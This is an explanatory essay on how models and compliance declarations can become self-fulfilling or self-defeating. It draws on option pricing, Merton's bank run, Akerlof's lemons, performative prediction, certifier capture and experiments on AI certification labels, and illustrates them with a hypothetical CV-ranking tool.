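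Option prices never returned to the old pattern. Rubinstein repeated his test on index options, and the error between the widest strikes rose from 0.7% in 1986 to 7.0% in 1988 and 15.3% in 1992. By then options with low strikes had implied volatilities of about 19%, against 12.5% for those with high strikes. Traders call this pattern a volatility skew, or a "smile". It meant that protection against a large fall had become more expensive, and Rubinstein suggested that investors were suffering from "crash-o-phobia". *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* shows the same slope in prices from January 1994 and proposes an extension of Black-Scholes to fit it.

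### How use of a model can affect its accuracy

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, divided the possible effects into four classes. Each of the first two includes the classes below it, and the last two are opposites. He named the third after Barry Barnes, whose examples of outlaws and money came up earlier.

| Class | What happens | In the options market | With the CV tool |
|---|---|---|---|
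| Generic performativity | People use the model in practice | Traders carry Black's sheets | Staff use the legal requirements as a checklist |
| Effective performativity | Using it makes a difference | Firms compare options by implied volatility and trade differently | The launch slips by two months while staff finish the documentation |
| Barnesian performativity | Using it makes the world more like the model | Spreading evens out implied volatilities | Staff find and repair the fault with employment gaps, so the declaration becomes true |
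| Counterperformativity | Using it makes the world less like the model | Portfolio insurance deepens a crash that the model treats as impossible | Engineers tune the tool to the listed fairness measures, and good scores stop being a sign of fair treatment |

Generic performativity is fairly easy to detect, since a visitor to the trading floor could see the sheets. Detecting the other classes requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model, and MacKenzie warns that this will often involve some conjecture. Anyone who studies compliance will face the same problem, since a visitor to the software company could see the checklist on every desk without learning whether it had improved the tool.

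Counterperformativity can arise in several ways. In the crash, the insurers were following the model in good faith. People can also exploit a published model, as the sellers of mortgage securities did with credit rating models before 2008, and as the tuned CV tool does. MacKenzie and Bamford add a third way in New Left Review, in which people choose a model because they want to make it false. The Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between buyers and sellers of American exchange-traded options, uses a risk model to decide how much money traders' firms must deposit. If its model treated crashes as very unlikely, the corporation would suddenly demand much larger deposits when one happened, which could make the crash worse. To make extreme price movements rarer, it adopted a model that assumes they are fairly common, so its demands barely change when one happens. In the same way, a regulator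 that assumed many declarations were false, and inspected products accordingly, might make false declarations rarer.

### Why a badly wrong formula could not have lasted

MacKenzie rejects some readers' interpretation of performativity, that any formula would have come true if enough important people had adopted it. He imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that led their formula to give half or double the correct price, and that everyone had used it anyway. Either buyers or sellers would have consistently lost money, and others would have exploited the error through arbitrage.

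A call with a low strike shows how quickly this would happen. If a share costs $100 and the strike is $50, the correct formula gives a price of about $52. At half that price, anyone could buy the option for $26, use it at once to buy the share for $50, and sell the share for $100. At double the price, the option would cost $105, which is more than the share. A trader could then sell the option, buy the share for $100 in case the buyer wanted it, and be $5 ahead from the start. Neither trade requires a theory of options. Both work because an option is a claim on a share, whose price the faulty formula does not affect.

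Arbitrage is a weaker defence against mistakes about rare events, because a price that leaves out crashes may look right for years, whereas a trader loses money on the first trade if a price is wrong by half. Until October 1987, people who sold low-strike puts had collected their money and seen little reason to doubt the formula. Rubinstein observed that anyone who bought these puts before the crash and held them through that week would have made huge profits, which suggests, with hindsight, that the puts had been too cheap.

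### Did the formula really change prices?

The debate began with *Constructing a market, performing theory*, in which MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argued that option pricing theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it in arbitrage, not because it had revealed price patterns that already existed.

The new exchange may have lowered prices by itself, without the formula. Before 1973, brokers sold options one at a time, often to members of the public, on terms that varied so much that buyers could hardly compare them. The exchange standardised the contracts and let professionals compete to buy and sell them. Competition tends to bring down inflated prices. The exchange opened within weeks of the formula's publication, so nobody can fully separate their effects, as MacKenzie and Bamford acknowledge.

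Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, found that Chicago prices were at first even further from the model than prices in the old New York market, according to MacKenzie. This counts against the exchange as the whole explanation, though competition might have needed time to bring prices into line. The exchange also seems to explain the overall fall in prices better than the disappearance of gaps in implied volatility between strikes, since traders need a model to calculate implied volatility at all. But MacKenzie also cites work by Moore and Juh and by Mixon that found the model's broad features in option prices from before 1973, so some of the fit was older than the model. The case for performativity is therefore strongest for the narrow claim that spreading evened out implied volatilities in the years before the crash.

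The sociologist Kieran Healy accepts that spreaders and Rubinstein were looking for the same gaps, but he denies that this can explain the model's success. Traders with a wrong formula would have been in the same position, except that they would have lost money and abandoned the formula. He thinks the formula lasted because it was a real discovery about how to price options under the rules of that market. He adds that easier credit, faster computers and the end of fixed commissions also helped, and that these had little to do with the formula. If Healy is right, wide adoption of a set of compliance requirements would not improve AI systems unless the requirements were also good.

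According to MacKenzie, the formula's fit to option prices broke down after 1987 and has not recovered. This is a good argument against the view that the formula was always correct and the market gradually learned to use it. But it doesn't show that traders' use of the formula produced the earlier fit, because investors who had just learned that crashes happen would have changed their prices anyway.

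In *On Performativity*, Brisset (2017) draws a stronger conclusion from the crash. He argues that the model never became self-fulfilling, because the financial world never fitted the economic theory beneath it. He and MacKenzie may disagree partly about what has to come true for a model to count as self-fulfilling. Option prices came close to the formula's outputs for about a decade, but share prices never followed the well-behaved random walk that the formula assumed. A description can thus become accurate in the respect that people test while its assumptions stay false.

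Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah raise a more general doubt in their study of the American government's auctions of radio spectrum, for which economists used game theory. MacKenzie reads their work as suggesting that the theory was a gloss on a process that would have ended in much the same way without it. A company could similarly hire consultants and publish a compliance framework around decisions it had already made. Mirowski also fears that studies of successful performativity encourage complacency about economic models. MacKenzie and Bamford have some sympathy with this concern, which is partly why they want researchers to look for counterperformativity as well.

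### What could take the place of arbitrage for AI

The options market differs from a compliance claim because traders' own actions make up the price. If they all buy and sell a call at $10.45, its price is $10.45. Recruiters' beliefs about the CV tool can affect its error rate only by leading someone at the company to change the software.

The tool's *measured* error rate can differ from its actual one. Suppose the company evaluates the tool by asking the retailer how many of its new employees had ranked in the top 100. All of them had, because the recruiters followed the tool's ranking and read only the top 100 CVs, so the tool looks flawless. Spreading helped the formula pass Rubinstein's test in a similar way, but it really did change the prices that the formula was supposed to predict, whereas the good applicants with employment gaps are still at the bottom of the pile.

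Several people might try to expose a false declaration of compliance, but none of them is in as good a position as an arbitrageur who finds a mispriced option. She can see the price, calculate the error and trade without anyone's permission. Her trades shrink the error, and she keeps the profit, which is larger when the error is larger.

Users and applicants can report only the incidents they notice. If the tool crashes, the retailer will complain within the hour. If it ranks a good applicant 1,400th, she gets a rejection and the recruiters never learn her name. Someone who spots a problem usually earns nothing by reporting it, and the report changes nothing until the company or an authority acts on it.

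Lawsuits at least offer a reward, since an applicant who proved unlawful discrimination might win damages, and a lawyer might find hundreds of others with the same claim. But she first has to learn that a tool ranked her, then get evidence about how it ranked everyone else. The case could take years while the tool stays in use, and the company might settle without changing the software. Courts also deal only with breaches of the law, and a tool can be legal but bad at finding good applicants.

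Of all these parties, a rival software company has the motive most like an arbitrageur's. It could submit pairs of CVs identical except for an employment gap, publish the results and hope to win the retailer's business. This would work only if the retailer cared about the fault. With 2,000 applications for 30 posts, the retailer can probably fill them all with capable people even if the tool wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones, so the rival's discovery may be worth very little. The rival also has a reason to exaggerate, and to keep quiet about any fault its own tool shares, so buyers would still need some way to check its claims.

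Government inspectors have powers that the others lack, such as taking the tool off the market. But they do not normally profit from the errors they find, so the number of inspections depends on a budget and not on how many declarations are false. Suppose our company of 60 people saves €100,000 by leaving the fault alone. Its maximum fine is €240,000, so the fine alone would make the repair worthwhile only if the chance of paying it in full were above 42%. The threat of losing the European market is probably a stronger incentive for a firm with a turnover of €8 million, if the firm believes that an inspector will ever come.

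All of these checks work best on faults that occur often. A rival that submits a few hundred pairs of CVs will probably discover that the tool always marks down employment gaps, but it will probably miss a fault that appears only when a large local employer closes and thousands of people apply with the same recent gap. The company could sell the tool for years with a clean record before that happened, much as people sold low-strike puts before October 1987.

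## Formal models: when a declaration can make itself true

### A bank that is sound if people think it is

Option prices could move towards the Black-Scholes formula because traders' decisions set those prices. A bank's solvency similarly depends on what its depositors believe. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which was flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Each depositor hurried to withdraw his own money, and together the withdrawals made the bank insolvent.

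Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He gave no figures for his example of a bank, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a bank owes its depositors €100 million and has €20 million in cash and €90 million in loans. It is solvent by €10 million, but if it has to sell loans in a hurry, it gets only two thirds of their value. If depositors withdraw €40 million, the bank pays out its cash and sells €30 million of loans to raise the other €20 million. It just survives, with €60 million of loans to cover €60 million of deposits. If all the depositors withdraw at once, it can raise only €80 million of the €100 million it owes. So if the bank's president declares it sound, he will be right if at least 60% of the money stays in the bank, and wrong otherwise.

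Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict. The CV tool also stays the same whatever people believe about it, unless their beliefs lead the company to change the software.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, counts a belief as self-fulfilling only if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would change the outcome. The outcome itself must change, because if people only see what they expected to see, that is confirmation bias. At least some of those involved must also mistake the cause. A declaration would pass this test if the company repaired the tool because customers already thought it was fair, and everyone later concluded that it had been fair all along.

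The United States curbed bank runs by changing its banking laws, not by issuing better declarations. According to Merton, an average of 635 banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after Congress introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28. Insured depositors get their money back even if a rumour about their bank is true, so they have no reason to rush to withdraw it. The other laws probably helped too, so the drop may not be due to insurance alone.

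### Lemons and signals

Depositors run because they cannot tell a sound bank from an unsound one. Buyers of used cars have a similar problem, and George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed that it can destroy a market. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best of these cars will no longer sell, and the average car on offer is worth only 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold. Akerlof therefore counted the loss of honest trade, as well as the losses of cheated customers,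 among the costs of dishonesty.

*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) gives a version with only two qualities, which is easier to apply to CV tools. Suppose a carefully built tool is worth €100,000 a year to a retailer, and its maker needs €80,000 per customer to stay in business. A carelessly built tool is worth €40,000, and its maker needs €20,000. Retailers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value. If a quarter of the tools are careless, the average is €85,000 and the careful makers can stay in business. If half are careless, the average is €70,000 and the careful makers leave the market.

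A declaration will not help careful makers if careless ones can issue it just as easily. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out what makes a signal informative. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, employers cannot tell them apart, and education costs the less productive workers twice as much in money and effort. Education does not make anyone more productive, but if employers pay 2 to people with enough of it and 1 to everyone else, only the more productive workers may find it worth getting. Each new group of hires then confirms the employers' belief that workers with that much education produce more.

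The strictness of an audit matters in the same way as the amount of education employers demand. Suppose a certificate brings in €1 million of extra business, and the audit costs a careful company half as much as a careless one, which has more to put in order. If a lax audit would cost the careless company €0.6 million, both companies get certified and the certificate doesn't distinguish them. If a strict audit would cost it €2.4 million, neither applies, because even the careful company would spend €1.2 million to gain €1 million. The certificate separates them only if the audit would cost the careless company between €1 million and €2 million.

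In Spence's model, educated workers were already productive before they went to college. Similarly, a certificate could be a reliable sign of a careful company without changing what any company does. Researchers call a difference that existed before certification a selection effect, and a difference caused by certification a treatment effect. Spence also noted that a signal can work for one ability and not another. An audit of record-keeping is cheaper for tidy companies, so passing it is a sign of tidiness. It is a sign of a fair CV tool only if tidy companies also tend to make fair tools.

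### The economic case for certifying AI

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses these ideas to argue for certification. It distinguishes "credence attributes", which outsiders can detect only through many observations, from "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot detect at all. An outsider could discover that the CV tool marks down employment gaps by running a few hundred CVs through it, but could not discover that the company had skipped half its planned tests. A certifier could look into both, and companies might then raise their standards because they would get credit for it.

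Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification can fail. A company may hold a certificate without meeting its criteria, or the criteria may do little to solve the problem they were meant to address. Their suggestions for keeping certificates accurate include regular reassessment and independent assessors who collect their own evidence, neither of which the AI Act's internal control procedure requires. They also want failure to have serious consequences.

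Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that AI is already a market for lemons, in which developers that pay for safety teams cannot charge more for the result. In a survey they cite of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Voluntary disclosure does not solve this, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses also informs regulators, rivals and the lawyers of people who might sue, which it could avoid by keeping quiet. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to certify what systems achieve in use, instead of how developers organise their work.

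The survey suggests that investors feel unable to judge quality, which is one condition for a market for lemons. It does not show that careful developers are losing business or leaving the market.

A difference between cars and CV tools also limits the whole argument. Someone who buys a lemon suffers the harm herself, so she would pay more for a car she knew to be good. But the harm from an unfair CV tool falls mostly on applicants, so even a perfectly informative certificate would not make the retailer pay more for fairness unless it had another reason to want it, such as the risk of a lawsuit.

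### When it pays a developer to do the work

Signing a declaration costs an honest company and a dishonest one the same, so a signature can distinguish them only if the dishonest one expects a loss later. A simple calculation with invented figures shows when it would do so. Suppose a company will declare its system safe in any case, and customers will believe it, which is worth R to the company. The company can do the safety work first, at a cost c, or skip it and risk a loss L if somebody exposes the false declaration, which happens with probability d.

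- If it does the work, it gets R − c.
- If it skips the work, it gets R − d × L on average.

R, the value of customers' trust, is on both lines, so it cancels and doesn't affect the decision. The company does the work only if d × L is greater than c.

Suppose the work costs €2 million and exposure would cost €15 million. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected loss is €3 million and the company does the work. But if customers trust the declaration so much that they check less, and the chance falls to 10%, the expected loss is €1.5 million and the company skips the work. The two options cost the same when the chance of exposure is 2/15, or about 13%.

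The belief that the system is safe can therefore make it less safe. If every company did the work, customers would have little reason to check, and without checks no company would have a financial reason to do the work. A bank, by contrast, becomes safer as its depositors trust it more. In a footnote, Merton called a belief that makes itself false a "suicidal prophecy".

R does matter if exposure takes it away. The company then compares c with d × (L + R). If it can still lose only part of R, that part replaces R in the formula.

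| Situation | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Expected loss | Does the work for €2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers check carefully | 20% | €15 million | €3 million | Yes |
| Customers check less | 10% | €15 million | €1.5 million | No |
| They check less, and exposure also forfeits €10 million of business | 10% | €25 million | €2.5 million | Yes |
| The same, but the company has already earned €7 million of that business | 10% | €18 million | €1.8 million | No |

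Under these conditions a declaration can make itself true. Suppose a smaller company would lose only €8 million in fines and damages if exposed. At a 20% chance of exposure its expected loss is €1.6 million, so it has been skipping the work. It declares its system safe anyway and wins €10 million of new business, which it would also lose if exposed. Even if customers check a little less and the chance of exposure falls to 15%, the expected loss rises to 15% of €18 million, or €2.7 million. The company now does the work to protect its new business, and the declaration becomes true.

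So the effect of trust on safety depends on how much less people check and how much the company still has to lose. A company has more to lose when customers can cancel a subscription than when the sale is already complete. The calculation also assumes that safety work removes all risk of exposure. If a company that did the work still had a 5% chance of a €15 million loss, the work would be worth only €2.25 million even with careful checking, which barely covers its cost.

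### A better record for the same system

Less checking also makes a system appear to fail less often. Suppose recruiters use the CV tool 10,000 times a year and 2% of the results, or 200, are wrong. They check a random half of the results and find 100 failures. After the company displays a mark, they check only a fifth and find 40. The company can truthfully report that known failures have fallen by 60%, which gives recruiters who hear it another reason to check less. If they then check only a tenth, they will find 20. The tool still fails 200 times a year, but the number of failures that nobody notices has risen from 100 to 180.

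We can call this a detachment loop, because the tool's record becomes a less accurate measure of how well the tool works. As recruiters trust the tool more, they check fewer results and find fewer failures, which leads them to trust it still more. The tool could get worse without anyone knowing. Once recruiters check only a fifth of the results, its failure rate would have to rise from 2% to 5% before they found as many failures as they did at the start.

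Biggs describes a similar process in investment fraud. Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50% profit in 45 days, supposedly from trading in postal reply coupons. In such a scheme, new investors' money pays earlier investors their profits, which convinces more people to invest. For a while, the belief that the investment pays well is self-fulfilling, although there is no real business behind it. The scheme must eventually fail because it needs ever more new money. A detachment loop does not depend on growth, so it can last until a failure that people notice without checking.

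To avoid being misled, the recruiters could divide the number of failures they find by the number of results they check. They found 100 in 5,000 checks at first and 40 in 2,000 later, which is 2% both times. This works only if somebody counts the checks and the recruiters pick the results to check at random. If they drop the routine checks and look only at results that seem odd, the failure rate they calculate will rise even though the tool is the same. Only experiments and observation can establish how much a mark reduces checking in practice.

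### Stable predictions and good ones

In the 1950s, economists asked whether a forecast could still come true if publishing it changed how people behaved. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon found that there is always at least one forecast that comes true despite its effect on behavior, provided small changes in the forecast don't make the outcome jump (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

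Suppose an authority publishes an estimate of how many declarations of conformity are true. When the estimate is higher, buyers check less and fewer companies do the work needed to comply. Suppose that, as a result, the share that is actually true equals 90% minus half the published figure. If the authority publishes 90%, only 45% will be true, and if it publishes 20%, 80% will be. The estimate is accurate only if the authority publishes 60%. An authority that wants more declarations to be true should publish a lower figure, even though that figure will be inaccurate.

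Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They write θ for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the data that result once people act on its predictions. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is, and E stands for the average. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

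PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if no other settings would do better on the data that it has brought about:

θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

It is *performatively optimal* if no other settings would do better once people had reacted to them:

θₒ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The definitions differ only in the last pair of brackets. Stability compares models on the same fixed data, while optimality evaluates each model on its own data.

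Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but their mathematics also applies to hiring. Suppose the retailer uses a tool to predict which new employees will pass their probation. If the predictions had no influence, 70% of those with an unbroken work history would pass, and 30% of those with a gap. But managers give more help to people with high scores, so every 10 points that a prediction is above 50% adds 2 points to the pass rate, and every 10 points below 50% subtracts 2. The tool first predicts 70% for people without gaps, and 74% pass. The company retrains it to predict 74%, and 74.8% pass. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 75% for people without gaps and 25% for people with them, which match the actual pass rates.

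The tool is now stable, and anyone who compares its predictions with the results will find it accurate. But the difference between the groups has grown from 40 points to 50, and the tool's predictions caused the extra 10. In general, each group's distance from 50% at the stable point is μ/(1 − ε), where μ is the distance without any influence (here 0.2) and ε is the strength of the influence (also 0.2).

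The optimal point is further out, at μ/(1 − 2ε). There the tool gives people without gaps an 83% chance of passing, and 77% pass. This prediction is too high, but the tool's average squared error is slightly lower because it has pushed the results further from 50:50, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. It widens the difference between the groups to 53 points, so the point is "optimal" only in minimizing the tool's error, and is no better for the applicants.

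The only stable point can also be the worst choice available by the model owner's own measure, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Their example is abstract, but a scheme for reporting faults has the same structure. Suppose a company puts effort θ into handling reports, and users respond by sending 1.5θ useful ones. Effort costs θ², and the benefit is the effort multiplied by the number of reports. With an effort of 1, the company gets 1.5 reports and a net gain of 0.5.

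The company then calculates that, with 1.5 reports, an effort of 0.75 would give a gain of 0.56. It cuts back to that level, but users notice and send only 1.125 reports, so the gain is 0.28. The company adjusts its effort to the new number of reports, users send still fewer, and this continues until both are practically zero. Zero effort is stable because handling reports that nobody sends would waste money. It is also the worst possible result, since any positive effort θ would have produced a gain of 0.5θ² once users had responded to it.

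Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own opinions repeated and cannot tell whether those opinions are reasonable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a recent survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains why this is hard to escape. Testing a model on the data it has brought about is enough to confirm that it is stable, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing what would happen under every alternative. An auditor who compares the company's claims with the company's own records is doing the easier test. At zero effort and zero reports, the records would support a claim that users have no complaints.

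### Who pays the certifier

The case for certification assumes an honest certifier, but certifiers often depend on fees from the companies they assess. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) modelled when such a certifier would refuse a bribe. In each round, a new producer offers one product with a quality between 0 and 1. Buyers pay what they expect it to be worth and learn its true quality only after using it. If they discover a false certificate, they never trust the certifier again.

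Suppose the certifier charges 0.25 and can inspect products at no cost. Producers with a quality above 0.5 then buy a certificate, and the rest sell without one at their average quality of 0.25. The certifier earns 0.25 from half of the producers, or 0.125 per round. A producer with a worthless product could sell it for 1 with a top certificate instead of 0.25 without, so he would pay a bribe of up to 0.75. That is six rounds of honest income, and the certifier will refuse only if its future business is worth at least as much. Strausz's general condition amounts to:

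δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p)

Here p is the fee, c is now the cost of an inspection, and δ is the amount the certifier would accept today in place of 1 in the next round. With the figures above, δ must be at least 0.86. The last term, λ, allows for bribes that are worth less to the certifier than they cost the producer, such as consultancy contracts instead of cash.

Low fees make bribes harder to refuse in this model. At a fee of 0.1, the certifier earns only 0.08 per round while the largest bribe is 0.9, so to refuse it the certifier would need to value its future business at more than 11 rounds of income. Competition has a similar effect, because a certifier with a fifth of the market has only a fifth as much future business to lose. Strausz concludes that honest certification favours high fees and a single large certifier, although he thinks actual cases of capture are fairly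 rare.

*Who Should Pay for Certification?* (Stahl and Strausz, 2010) found that society does better when sellers pay than when buyers do, because a seller who asks for an inspection also signals confidence in the product. Field experiments have since tested other ways of paying auditors. As a different safeguard, Pollrich and Wagner suggest that certifiers publish less precise results, which limits the bribes producers will offer.

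Strausz's certifier stays honest because every buyer finds out how good the product was, whereas the retailer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have worked. If buyers discovered only one false certificate in ten, the certifier in the example would need to value its future at about 60 rounds of income, instead of six, for refusing a bribe to make sense. That number rises further if buyers check less because they trust the certificate.

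## Experiments on users: what a certification label does to trust and checking

The formal models don't determine how much a compliance mark raises trust or reduces checking. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure both effects by describing an AI system to people with and without a certification label. Most of these researchers choose at random who sees the label, so any difference between the groups, apart from chance, comes from what the label leads people to believe.

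In these experiments, the researchers award the label themselves, to a system they have invented or simulated. No company has to pass an audit to get it, so the experiments cannot show whether certification changes how developers work. An invented hiring tool also has no error rate, so there is no fact about whether people are right to trust it more when it has a label.

### Labels that raised trust

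The Digital Trust Label, run by a Swiss foundation, goes to digital services that pass an audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested it on 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices), then rated their trust in each and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. They then read about the label and rated the same two systems again as certified ones. For the high-stakes uses, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use the systems rose from 53 to 61. For the low-stakes uses, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76.

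This survey had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing the label. Participants who read about an audit and then answer the same question again can guess how their answer is expected to change, so part of the rise may be politeness.

Three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing separate groups of people. In the first two, participants imagined applying to a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw MyJob with a label for trustworthy AI and others saw it without. A longer version of the label listed seven requirements from a European Commission expert group. In the third experiment, a sample resembling the British population rated systems for hiring, university admissions, and music or series recommendations. The table shows how many points the label added on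 scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Trust in competence | Trust in goodwill | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, mostly in Germany | Short | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, mostly in Germany | Short | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | The same | Long | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846, mostly in Britain | Long | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The label raised trust every time, but by very different amounts. The short label added about one point to trust in MyJob's competence in the first experiment and two in the second, although the researchers recruited both groups through social media and direct messages. The long label added 2.6 points among those young volunteers but only 0.8 in the British sample, whose average age was 47. The British figures are probably the better guide to the general public.

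People in the British comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", a statement that few real products carry. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect suspicion of the uncertified system rather than extra trust in the certified one.

The same experiment found some suspicion of this kind. Each participant rated two systems in a row, and the second never had a label. People who had just seen a certified system rated the second one's competence at 3.9, against 4.2 among people whose first system was also uncertified. Their intention to use it was also 0.3 points lower, but their trust in its goodwill was not significantly lower. The effects are small, but they do not depend on how good the unlabelled system is. If the maker of a good CV tool cannot afford an audit, the tool may lose some of the trust it deserves when a rival is certified.

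De Almeida and colleagues conclude that labels increase adoption through trust. Their participants reported trust and intentions in one questionnaire about an imaginary product, so the study did not measure actual adoption. The question about intentions also fits the hiring scenario badly, because job applicants seldom choose whether a company uses software to rank them.

The rise in trust in goodwill is odd, because one of the statements used to measure it was "MyJob cares about my well-being", and an audit gives no reason to believe that. On Ryan's account of trust, software cannot have goodwill at all.

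A study of driver assistance hints at a similar effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read expert guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then judged systems that help with route planning, parking and steering. The choice of word made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI for a poor outcome, how useful they found it, or whether they intended to use it. The groups differed on two of 13 comparisons, with the "trustworthy" group rating the AI as easier to use and more benevolent, but with that many comparisons, one or two differences could easily be chance. Because everyone saw one word or the other, the study cannot show what either adds to an unlabelled system.

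### Labels that made no difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, found that seals did not generally raise trust in AI systems, although trust did rise when people trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals based on verification of the system, but they understood these least.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property for every possible input. A developer might prove, for example, that an investment program never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who says she dislikes risk. Testing can only show that the program made no such recommendation in the cases tried. Developers can rarely offer stronger evidence than a proof for such a property. If users respond to the quality of the evidence behind a label, a proof should impress them more than a certificate.

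*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined they had inherited €100,000 and decided how much to let a bank's adviser invest. One group got a program called FinBot with no information about its quality. A second group read that TÜV, a German inspection body known for checking cars, had certified FinBot. A third read that its correct functioning had been "formally proven". The rest got a human adviser.

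Average trust in FinBot was 3.16 out of 5 with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. Trust was slightly lower with either one, but the differences could easily be due to chance. With about 130 people in each group, the study was large enough to detect an effect like those in the table above, and its results are hard to reconcile with the certificate raising trust by much more than a tenth of a point.

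The effect on how much money people entrusted is less clear. They entrusted an average of about €51,700 to the plain FinBot, €54,500 to the certified one and €56,000 to the proven one. The medians differ more, at €50,000 without the proof and €65,000 with it, and Tausch and colleagues suggest that a seal may influence behaviour without people noticing. But individual amounts ranged from nothing to the whole inheritance, so a gap of €4,300 between two averages would turn up about one time in four even if the proof had no effect.

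People who read about the proof felt they had a clearer idea of how FinBot worked (3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95). The study had explained little about what a formal proof is, so some of that clarity may have been an illusion.

### Why the results conflict

A label's effect may depend partly on who issues it. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, who wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they assess. An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) wanted a central body so that companies could not all invent their own labels. The result from Wischnewski and colleagues also suggests that the issuer matters, although people who trust certifiers may also be readier to trust AI. But the issuer cannot explain everything, since TÜV is well known in Germany and its certificate made no difference for FinBot.

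The wording is a more likely explanation for that case. People who saw the TÜV certificate also read that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", whereas people in the British experiment read that a panel of experts had checked the system and that the label meant it "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy". Neither study tested this explanation by showing the same certificate with and without the caveat. If it is right, a company that wants its certificate to raise trust has a reason to leave the caveat out.

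Detail can raise trust even when people misunderstand it. In the second MyJob experiment, the long label raised trust by about half a point more than the short one. But when Scharowski and colleagues asked 12 interviewees what the Digital Trust Label's criteria meant, 11 had roughly the right idea of security, while only two had expected what "fair user interaction" covers. That criterion requires, among other things, that a service treat all its users equally and not vary prices according to their data. A job applicant could easily read it as a promise of fair ranking, although the user of a CV tool is the retailer, not the applicant.

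People have misread labels outside AI in similar ways. Tausch and colleagues cite research from 1999 on a seal that certified the business and security practices of online shops. Shoppers took the seal as a sign that the products were good.

People may also want a label that does not address their concerns. In the Swiss survey, 81% of respondents preferred an AI system with the label, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. At least a quarter therefore preferred the labelled system without agreeing that it did so.

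The studies' results conflict less than they seem to on whether labels matter more when the stakes are high. Scharowski and colleagues concluded that they do, whereas the British experiment found no such difference. In the Swiss survey, trust rose by nine points for high-stakes uses and seven for low-stakes ones, but the rise also varied more between people when the stakes were high. Relative to that variation, both increases are about half a standard deviation. Only willingness to use the systems rose clearly more for high-stakes uses, by 0.47 standard deviations compared with 0.27 for low-stakes ones. The low-stakes systems had started at 72 out of 100, so they had less room to rise.

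Perhaps the biggest difference between a questionnaire and real life is how little the participants know about the system. Someone who reads one paragraph about MyJob has almost nothing to go on except the label, whereas a recruiter who has used a CV tool for a year has seen thousands of its results.

### What happens once people use the system

In one study, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The systems varied in reliability, and only some were certified. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes the main results for business readers, but it is less dependable than the study itself, so the figures call for some caution.

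Before using the system, people trusted it more if it was certified (an average score of 3.53, against 3.19 if it wasn't). They also scored lower on vigilance (3.67 against 3.87). Nobody had seen any results yet, so the vigilance scores can only measure how closely people expected to check. The drop is about 5%, much smaller than in the earlier example of a detachment loop, where recruiters went from checking half the results to checking a fifth.

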